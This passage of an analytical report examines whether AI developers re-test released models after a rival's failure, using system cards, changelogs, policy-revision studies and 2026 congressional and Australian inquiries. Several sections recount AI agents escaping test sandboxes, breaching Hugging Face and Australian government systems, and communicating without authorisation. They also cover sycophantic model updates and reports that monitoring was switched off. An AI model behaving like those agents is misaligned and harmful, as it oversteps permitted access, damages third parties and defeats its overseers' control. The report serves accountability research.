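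The GPT-4o episode may still have led Anthropic to move an existing research test into its launch documents, or to give it more space. But their coverage of sycophancy hardly supports even this weaker claim. Suppose Anthropic had a 95% chance of covering sycophancy if it was responding to OpenAI's failure, and an 80% chance if it was continuing its earlier work. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which would raise a reader's probability that Anthropic was responding from 50% to 54%. These numbers are also invented, but any plausible ones would give a ratio close to 1.

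Google also knew how to test for sycophancy well before April 2025, since researchers at Google DeepMind published a study in 2023 that measured it and proposed a way to reduce it. Google's report on Argon contains sycophancy results, but it came out about 17 months after the withdrawal, far outside any sensible window. By the end of 2025, the topic was common enough that Mamirov and colleagues made it a separate item in their scoring scheme, worth 2 points out of 100. A developer that added the test in 2026 may only have been following normal practice.

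A more specific result would be better evidence of a response. If Anthropic had recreated the conversations in which GPT-4o went wrong and published a score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which customers were using in April 2025, the test's content would link it to the failure. The word "sycophancy" in the list of topics for a new model is not enough to establish that link.

### Launches after July 2026

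The breaches during cybersecurity tests in 2026 gave developers something much more specific to write about. OpenAI disclosed the first on 21 July. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 three days later, so it must have written most of that model's system card before the disclosure. The *System Card* (2026) states in its summary that Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties.

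The table covers the launches that followed. "Not established" means the point is open, not that the developer left the subject out. A launch marked "Not coded" may or may not have a card. No row is marked "No document found", which would be a stronger entry than either because it requires a search up to a stated date.

| Launch | Containment of tests | Review of past runs | Another developer's incident |
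|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Card cites "recent incident disclosures" from cybersecurity tests | Published separately, in posts | Unclear, since the phrase names no developer |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes, tightened after OpenAI's own Hugging Face breach | None in the overview, the section on internal use or the tests of obeying restrictions | None in those sections |
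| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Card refers to a Risk Report that has a section on sandboxing | Published separately, in posts | Unclear; the launch post mentions "real incidents" without saying whose |
| Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September | Launch announcement lists stronger sandboxing | Not established | Not established |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Grok 4.7 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
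| Mistral Large 4 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |

Anthropic made the most visible change. In its card of 1 September, it raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed this to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later. Because Anthropic states the cause, readers don't have to infer it from the dates. But the disclosures by then included Anthropic's own incidents as well as OpenAI's and Meta's, and its explanation does not distinguish between them. The higher rating is also a judgement rather than a test result.

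Anthropic first explained the new rating in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report is periodic, covers several models at once, and includes a section on sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems) in training and evaluations. Such a report is a more natural place than a launch card to reassess models already in use, because it doesn't depend on a product launch.

The third column of the table could mislead a reader who looked only at system cards, since Anthropic published the findings of its reviews elsewhere. A review covers the past behavior of older models, so it doesn't fit well in a document about a new one. A blank in that column is therefore very weak evidence that a developer never searched its records.

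Anthropic writes in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that it had broadened its alignment tests to include "scenarios modeled on real incidents". Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was recreating elements of its own incidents and of those at other companies, so the new scenarios probably draw on both. If so, this is the closest example in the table to a test added because of another developer's failure. Even then, the post concerns a newly launched model, not one already released.

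OpenAI's explanation shows how one change can have several causes. The company writes in the Astra card that it imposed strict controls on training and evaluations after the Hugging Face breach. Soon afterwards it decided that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level in its scheme for rating cyber abilities, and it strengthened the controls again. In its post on preparing the model for release, OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the breach but that the company applied the lessons to it anyway. Astra's abilities alone would have justified much of this work, and a competitor with a similarly capable model would have the same reason to do it.

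That makes Google's announcement hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google named four areas where it had to strengthen safeguards before wider release, including sandbox hardening. Google might have done this because of OpenAI's breach. But its own Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, Argon was its most capable model so far, and its chief executive had just signed a White House accord that called for stronger internal controls. Any of these would be enough to explain the change, and readers can't tell from the announcement which one did.

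### What published results leave out

Even when a developer publishes a result, outsiders can rarely repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) measures how often the necessary details are missing. It covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The researchers grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and checked each for a few basic settings needed to run the test again.

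At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of these combinations. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the *temperature*, which controls how random the answer is, was missing from 93.9%. For tests of agents, Reuel and colleagues also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits placed on the run, but found neither in any of them.

Those limits matter for the failures of 2026 because a model that attacks the wrong target only after many failed attempts at the right one may look safe in a test that stops early. If a developer reported that its model had never attacked a planted flag, a reader would need to know how long each run lasted to judge how reassuring that result was.

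Developers documented their results less well than outsiders did. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. Outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers supplied 0.0%.

The study also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. That party was often not the model's developer. Results reported by the developer alone were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and accounted for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The main problem is that nobody else has confirmed these results. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

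For similar reasons, thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, wants every developer to run every other developer's tests. Readers would then have a second result for many measures, and developers would adopt a competitor's new test without waiting for a failure. But if developers ran the tests only on new models, coverage of models already released would not improve.

None of these percentages measures how many tests developers keep private, because Reuel and colleagues could count only published results. If a developer privately re-tested its March model, for example, the 96.5% would not change. The collection also draws heavily on public leaderboards and standard testing software, so it probably contains few of the custom tests that developers build after an incident.

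The study suggests that, without outside pressure, a developer that publishes a re-test will probably give a score but leave out much of what a reader needs to interpret it. Poor documentation is so common that it is hardly evidence that a particular developer is hiding something.

### Late and missing cards

The before-and-after method assumes that each launch has a card published on the same day. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental" and published a short model card about three weeks later. A fuller technical report followed in June. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update between the launch and the June report, so a researcher would place Gemini 2.5 Pro before that failure if sorting by launch date, but after it if sorting by the date of the report. If that report contained a new test, Google could have run it at any point up to June, on a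 model that people had been using since March.

A late document is therefore bad for customers at launch, but a researcher can occasionally learn more from it than from a punctual one. To use it, the researcher has to record the launch date, the document date and, if the developer gives it, the test date. Few developers give a test date.

Argon raises a smaller version of the same problem. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, when a group of trusted cyber defenders already had access. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's safety work 13 days later, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October. The delay is easier to defend than the one in 2025 because access was limited at first. Still, a survey of cards on 1 October would have had to leave Argon's row open, while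 the same survey two weeks later would have had 217 pages to code.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card but no long technical paper like the one for Llama 3, so the record is thin but not missing. Mamirov and colleagues note that the Llama 4 documents emphasise topics such as environmental footprint, safeguards and fine-tuning. Their automated system searched blogs, code repositories and reports as well as cards, and graded how fully a document covered each subject. Meta was among the providers that scored around 80%. A high score does not show that the developer published on time or tested anything new.

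Developers sometimes release a new product without its own system card. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing o3 card, saying that the underlying model was the same. That may be reasonable, but a researcher who counts only new cards would leave that launch out of the sample.

Leaving out launches without system cards can distort the result. Suppose six developers launch models after a failure, four publish cards, and three of those cards report a test for the problem. That is 75% of the published cards but only half of the launches. If the developers that ignore a competitor's failure also skip the card, the 75% figure will make the industry look more responsive than it was. The two developers without cards may also have tested, so a researcher can claim only that at least three of the six did.

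## Changelogs and revised policies: what the stated changes leave out

System cards come out at launches, and a competitor's failure may happen months before the next launch. In the meantime, a re-test of a model already released might appear in other public records that developers update: notes on model changes, the instructions they give their models, descriptions of intended behaviour, and safety policies. Most of these list only changes, so a re-test that found nothing wrong would usually leave no entry.

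### Where a re-test could appear

Release notes come closest to a running history of a model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly cover launches, retirements and style changes, such as a March 2026 update that cut down on phrases like "You'll never believe". Occasionally they include a finding. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was withdrawing an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI would have had no reason to write that entry if the monitoring had detected no rise.

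A search has to cover more than one changelog, because a change such as a new confirmation step before an agent deletes files could easily appear in the product's notes and not the model's. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* are a separate page about the product, with entries for late October 2026 on account switching and usage allowances. Anthropic's *Release Notes* are divided into notes for its API, its apps and its system prompts.

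A *system prompt* contains the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) reports that Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024 and promised to keep them current. These prompts don't record test results, but they can show safeguards. If another company's agent deleted some backups and a week later Claude's prompt gained a line about asking before deleting them, readers would have the line's exact wording and approximate date, but no evidence that Anthropic had tested Claude first.

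Behaviour specifications are even weaker evidence of testing. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI announced four updates to it between September 2025 and August 2026. The first added that agents should minimise irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones, which is roughly the rule an agent breaks when it deletes backups. Such an update shows that OpenAI had thought about the problem, but not how often its models follow the rule.

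A safety framework is a developer's policy on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release without further safeguards, and how the developer will test for them. Frameworks mostly contain rules about testing, and developers publish the results elsewhere. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it also logs events on the version-history page of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it posted there that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In an earlier entry it admitted to finishing a round of evaluations three days late. A developer could log a re-test that found no problems in the same way. In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its approach to "off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models", which seem the most natural place to report a re-test prompted by outside news.

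### Two entries from the summer of 2026

On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic issued version 2 of its Frontier Compliance Framework. This is a second, separate policy that follows the language of California's frontier AI law. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise such policies, reproduces the changelog. The main entry concerns a revised threshold under the heading "Sabotage and Loss of Control". A reader who knew only the dates could easily take this for a response to the breach.

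Anthropic's wording suggests that it revised its compliance framework for a reason other than OpenAI's disclosure. It wrote that it had changed the threshold for automated research to match version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, 13 days before the disclosure. The gap of about two weeks between the policy and the framework was also normal, since Anthropic had changed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in the policy on 26 May and in the framework on 8 June.

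Anthropic was already reviewing old test runs that week in response to OpenAI's disclosure, but the changelog doesn't mention the review. The entry gave readers no basis for inferring that Anthropic was checking its own models, although that inference would have been correct. Anyone who took the omission as a sign that Anthropic wasn't checking them would have been wrong.

OpenAI's entry of 18 August is even less informative. It came 19 days after Anthropic published its three incidents, and it was the first in the model release notes since 9 July. It lists changes to the Model Spec, including guidance on relationships with teenagers, a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and a few small edits. None of these changes has an obvious connection with models breaking out of tests, and OpenAI named no incident or other developer. A likelihood ratio much above 1 would be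 hard to defend for this entry. The notes also have no entry for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own most serious incident of the year, which it disclosed in separate posts. The lack of an entry about re-testing after another developer's incident is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI didn't re-test.

### How Zhu measured undisclosed changes

When a developer changes something, its account of the change may be incomplete. Zhu measured how incomplete these accounts are for safety frameworks, where outsiders can compare the old text with the new. Zhu collected every public version that could be found from the twelve developers that published a framework after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, along with whatever each had published about its revisions. Seven of the twelve had at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve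 of these pairs.

A commitment is a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu counts a change to one as *material* if it alters at least one of six things:

- its scope
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- the strength of the obligation
- what the developer will disclose
- the consequence of a result

Replacing "will" with "may" is material, and rewording a sentence at the same strength is not.

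For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is *announced*. It is *partially announced* if the account identifies the commitment, or the class it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance, and *silent* if the account doesn't identify it at all. The *silent revision rate* then has two versions:

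strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework contained 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3 of them in the changelog, partially announced 5 and left out 13. The strict omission rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is (13 + 5) / 21, or 86%. The lenient rate is 13 / 21, or 62%. In one of the partially announced changes, Microsoft went from promising to discuss improvements to the framework every six months to promising to do so at least every twelve. It described this in the changelog only as "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader couldn't tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.

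Zhu found some kind of account for eight of the twelve pairs and none for the other four, which were all xAI's.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
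| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The gap between the two totals is the 34% of changes that were partially announced. Itemised accounts did somewhat better than narrative ones, with a strict rate of 61% against 70%, but with only eight pairs the difference could be due to chance. Longer accounts were not much better than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and still left 58 of 86 changes unannounced or only partially announced.

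Anthropic has published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, but not for that one. Zhu examined one of the redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three. Zhu concludes that the law should require developers to list each material change.

### Which changes went unannounced

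Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments as well lowers the share to 48%. The study therefore shows that developers usually loosened existing commitments when they changed them, but not that frameworks became weaker overall.

Developers were also less open about changes that weakened a policy than about changes that strengthened one. On the strict rate, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient rate, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but they were more likely to be vague when they mentioned a weakening. Zhu doesn't infer that developers intended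 to hide anything, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

Some of the unannounced changes concern when a developer has to test again. Anthropic's version 2.2 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of training scale) or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. In another of Zhu's examples, a promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". OpenAI made its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this change.

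To argue that a developer must have re-tested because its policy required it, a researcher needs to know that the requirement was still in force on the day the other developer's model failed. The developer's own summary of its policy revisions is not a reliable way to find out.

### How far the findings carry

Claude did the first pass of coding, and every later check also used Claude models. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases. The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but less on how fully the developer had announced it. On that second question, two further Claude models scored about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu's codes, below the 0.667 minimum for even tentative conclusions.

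When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The 30% therefore seems much less certain than its published margin of about five points suggests. The finding about weakenings still held after the re-examination, but it depends on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, which the coders disagreed about most.

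The rates also depend on the unit of counting. Developers tend to write changelogs by theme, so splitting one commitment into three can turn one omission into three. When Zhu counted by document section instead, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%. The study also has no comparison with other regulated industries, so it does not show whether AI developers are unusually bad at describing their revisions.

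Zhu did not examine changelogs for models, and nobody could calculate the same rate for them from public records. The calculation needs a complete list of changes. Anyone can make that list for a policy by comparing two public texts, but developers rarely publish enough about a model to make one. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) detected some unannounced changes by testing models repeatedly in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Developers can also be unaware of a change. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 and unintentionally shortened its "Extended" setting as well. The release notes did not include this until 4 February, when OpenAI reversed it.

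The study is still a reason not to infer too much from a missing entry. Suppose model changelogs failed to clearly announce 64% of real changes, as framework changelogs did on the strict rate. If no change had been made, there would certainly be no announcement. Finding none would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.64 and lower a 50% belief in a change to 39%. A re-test that found nothing is even less likely to leave an entry. If the chance of no entry were 95%, an invented but plausible figure, finding no entry would lower a 50% belief in a re-test only to 49%.

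### Keeping a reliable record of versions

To find out what a developer changed after another developer's model failed, a researcher needs the policy text from before the failure, and developers don't always keep it available. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog with four entries, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

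Version numbers don't reliably show whether a policy has changed either. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement for version 1.1 of its framework had two material ones, so two people citing "version 1.1" could be describing different rules. One of these changes narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced existing systems to only those that exceed them.

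Researchers can detect such replacements by comparing file hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the standard Zhu used, changing a single character produces a different string, so if the hash of today's download differs from last month's, the file has changed, whatever its label. The hash doesn't show whether the change matters. When Microsoft replaced a file to repair garbled text, the hash would have changed even though the commitments stayed the same. A researcher should therefore save the original file and a plain-text copy, and compare the text whenever the hash changes.

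Each copy also needs a capture date, separate from the date the developer gives. OpenAI's release notes list their last update as "2 days ago", which is meaningless in a saved copy unless the researcher recorded when they saved it. A saved copy can also be out of date. A copy of Anthropic's version history saved in June 2026 would end at version 3.3. Anyone who used it to interpret the changelog entry of 24 July would find no version 3.4, and might wrongly attribute the entry to OpenAI's breach.

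An edit happened between the last capture of the old text and the first capture of the new text, so more frequent captures date it more precisely. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, has captured 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, so it can usually date an edit to within about half a day. Terms of use are unlikely to mention model tests, so a researcher would have to set up similar captures for release notes and safety frameworks. The Internet Archive can fill some gaps, and it is independent of both the developer and the researcher.

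*Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) converts Anthropic's published prompts into a format that shows the differences between versions line by line. Willison calls the dates attached to the versions "fake" because he created all the versions at once from Anthropic's page. The timeline helps readers find what changed, but it is not independent of Anthropic's history and adds no evidence of when the changes happened. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, directs readers to a separate collection of Claude's prompts by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, which is more useful for checking whether Anthropic's history is complete.

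A researcher who has two dated versions of a policy can list the differences before reading the developer's account of what changed. Reading the account first makes it easy to look only for the changes it describes. A new test, a new trigger for testing, or any mention of the other developer's failure may point to a re-test.

### The Midas Project's monitor

The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and what the project considers violations of those policies. The Midas Project calls itself a watchdog and lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its aims, so readers should check its interpretations against the texts. Zhu used trackers like this to find possible revisions but never as the only evidence for one.

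The Midas Project can also produce evidence by questioning companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google's February 2026 update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning benchmark. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson first replied that the older model's evaluations applied. When the Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety tests, which showed that the updated model was safe enough to release.

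No competitor's failure prompted those evaluations, so they were not a re-test in the sense used here. But a private test that no changelog records can become public in this way. The second answer is only slightly better evidence than a general assurance, because Gallagher reports no date, method or figures with it, and it came only after the first answer did not settle the matter.

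## Staff statements, leaks and records obtained by courts and legislators

A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the company had run further safety tests on Gemini, but outsiders had no evidence of them beyond that statement. Researchers looking for re-tests often have to rely on evidence like this. Employees comment officially, post under their own names, talk to reporters anonymously and testify to legislators, and courts can order companies to hand over documents. Researchers might learn from any of these sources about a re-test that no system card or changelog mentions. Companies choose their official comments carefully but have little control over leaks, so the two tend to reveal different things.

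### Weighing a statement

A convincing statement must name a test, a model version and a date, and it must come from someone in a position to know, which can be hard to judge from a job title. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led one of the inquiries into the breaches of summer 2026. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) cited OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen models communicating without authorisation in late May but nobody had escalated the matter. If an OpenAI spokesperson had said in June that the company had seen no such communication, they could have been mistaken rather than dishonest.

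An admission is more believable than a boast only if it embarrasses the speaker. An anonymous employee who criticises a company may lose nothing by exaggerating.

It also matters whether outsiders can check the claim. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior" seen in its three incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. He was partly right, because outsiders can't recreate the incidents without the logs. But they can give the public product a similar task and see whether the safeguards prevent the behavior. They have no similar way to check a claim about what a company did privately in July.

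### Official comments

Irregular, the supplier whose tests led to breaches at four developers, gave a typical general assurance on 5 August, the day Meta confirmed its incident. Irregular said there were "no current open issues", Pardesi and Dey reported. Irregular later said it had notified every relevant developer in late July, so by 5 August it knew about Google's case, which Google did not mention publicly until September. The statement may have been accurate if "open" meant "not yet fixed". But Irregular could have said this whether or not any of its customers had tested their models, so the statement's likelihood ratio as evidence of a re-test by any developer is about 1.

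OpenAI's comment in early September was more informative, but it could also mislead. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its broader review had found nothing to match the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale. This at least shows that OpenAI claimed to have done a broader review. However, OpenAI had learned in August that one of its models had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government about this on 10 September, the day TechSpot's article appeared.

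OpenAI's assurance was therefore probably true, since the Medicare breach was much smaller than the one at Hugging Face. But few readers would have guessed that it was consistent with a breach of a government system. Anthropic described its search of 481 million transcripts similarly, saying that it had found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew of. There is no evidence that Anthropic left out anything comparable, but such statements don't show what a developer found below the stated level of severity.

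### Staff posts and leaks

Employees who speak for themselves are freer to criticise. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

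But as reported, Coxon named no test, model or date, and it is hard to say whether the criticism is evidence for or against re-testing. A company preoccupied with its rivals might neglect to check its older models, or it might hurry to test for a rival's embarrassing fault so that it could advertise a clean result.

In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, quoted another insider, an OpenAI staffer who had told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". The staffer gave no dates, but Casar (2026) wrote in his own letter to OpenAI that agents had first got past its internet controls on 26 May, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. Evaluations continued each time. The staffer's remark therefore looks broadly right, at least about the weeks before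 the breach became public. However, it was about incidents at OpenAI itself, not about tests run in response to other developers' failures.

Leaks can also seem better supported than they are, because one report gets repeated. Reuters reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some of OpenAI's earlier tests. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), House Democrats cited that report and asked OpenAI to describe each case. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* then covered the letter and repeated the claim. The three documents therefore provide only one source for the claim. According to Casar, as of 2 September OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the claim in any document.

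The most useful leaks supply details that an official statement left out. Meta didn't name the model involved in its incident, but The Information did, and also reported that the model had altered another company's internal environment. A comparable leak about a re-test would have to include the model version and the date of the test. A leak showing only that staff were worried after a competitor's failure would establish that they knew about the failure, but not that they re-tested.

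### The October hearing in Sydney

On 6 October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee questioned AI companies on subjects including OpenAI's breaches of government websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that Anthropic had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face breach. He said of breaches like OpenAI's in Australia, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

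Orr was a good witness on this point because his job put him in a position to know, the figure is consistent with the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic had already announced, and misleading a parliamentary committee is riskier than misleading a reporter. His answer also made Anthropic look good, since he gave it at a hearing where its main competitor was apologising.

The agencies that run the websites could check Orr's claim against their own logs, but they might not notice an intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the same hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't emailed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

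KBC describes the review in Orr's answer as an effort to detect breaches, like OpenAI's, of Australian government websites. But Anthropic announced its search on 9 September, and Australia's prime minister didn't reveal the breaches until later that month. If Orr meant this search, Anthropic cannot have designed it with the Australian breaches in mind, though it may have gone back to the results afterwards. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's own missed incident are more likely reasons for the search.

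That doesn't necessarily weaken the finding, because a general search can cover more than one aimed at a single country. But it means Orr's testimony is hardly independent evidence that the search took place, since Anthropic had already announced it. The testimony added only the negative answer about Australia.

Orr was also describing a retrospective review. If the search was thorough, Claude had not broken into an Australian government website in the runs that Anthropic recorded. Only a re-test could show whether Claude would do so if given the same task as OpenAI's model. Executives from Google and Microsoft were also at the hearing, but KBC reports nothing from them about whether their companies had checked.

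A thorough search of past test records can be expensive. OpenAI was reviewing records of its agents' tests back to November 2025. According to Information Age, the company said the week before the hearing that the material came to about 50 petabytes, and that it was using around 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a month would cost at least $15 million. By that week, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A developer with no public scandal of its own would have much less reason to spend so much, and a cheaper search might miss most of what a search on this scale would find. Running one new test on one existing model would probably cost far less.

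### What other inquiries asked

Most official inquiries in 2026 questioned developers that had already admitted a failure, which helps explain why the inquiries produced so little about re-tests.

In June, before the breaches, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including model sycophancy (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the hacking, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). Alabama, one of the 15, opened its own investigation on 24 August (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

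Without a preservation request, a company might delete its test logs in the ordinary course of business. The states sent this one to OpenAI, so it gave Google and xAI no reason to keep records of what they did in the week after OpenAI's disclosure.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. In a letter of 9 September, he asked 16 questions and called for records of OpenAI's policies, procedures and handling of rogue agents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about an internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports. Another developer would need such details to judge whether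 its own models might do the same.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told Reuters that the agency planned to issue formal demands for information and compel testimony from several leading developers and METR, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The agency could therefore ask every developer whether it had checked its models after 21 July. But it generally keeps what companies give it confidential during an investigation, so it might learn the answers long before the public does.

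| Inquiry | Sent to, or heard from | Did anyone raise another developer's failure? | Was there a public reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena from 42 attorneys general, June | OpenAI | No, as reported | A general statement |
| Request from 15 states, by early August | OpenAI | No, as reported | OpenAI promised to take it seriously and publish a technical report |
| Letters from House Democrats, August and September | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, to Anthropic in September | Yes, to the August letters |
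| Blumenthal's seven questions, September | OpenAI | No | Not established |
| Hawley's 16 questions, September | OpenAI | Not established | A general statement |
| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | Several developers and METR | Not established | Not established |
| Australian parliamentary hearing, October | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Yes, Anthropic answered about OpenAI's breaches | Yes, in open session |

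Hawley had also focused on one company in 2025, when he opened an investigation into Meta after press reports that its chatbots had engaged children in "sensual" conversations. *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025) describes a demand to Meta for all relevant documents, although other companies' chatbots could have had the same fault. By November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were raising incidents across the industry, but they wrote to a White House task force rather than developers, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

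### The letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

The House Democrats' letters produced the most public material, because Casar's office published both companies' replies. Casar had asked the companies to release their logs, and neither did. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Representative Casar, 2026) records his view that both replies were insufficient.

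In their August letter, the lawmakers asked OpenAI whether it had rules for reporting incidents to other AI developers, and whether it had shared any information about this one with them. The question bore directly on whether those developers could re-test. In his September follow-up, Casar complained that OpenAI had named no law enforcement or government agency with which it had shared information, but he didn't return to the question about developers.

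Casar came closer to asking about a peer failure when he wrote to Anthropic again. He cited OpenAI's late-May warning, which nobody had escalated, and asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had also seen unusual activity before 23 July. He was asking Anthropic to check its own records for the kind of failure OpenAI had, but he did not ask it to run a new test of its models.

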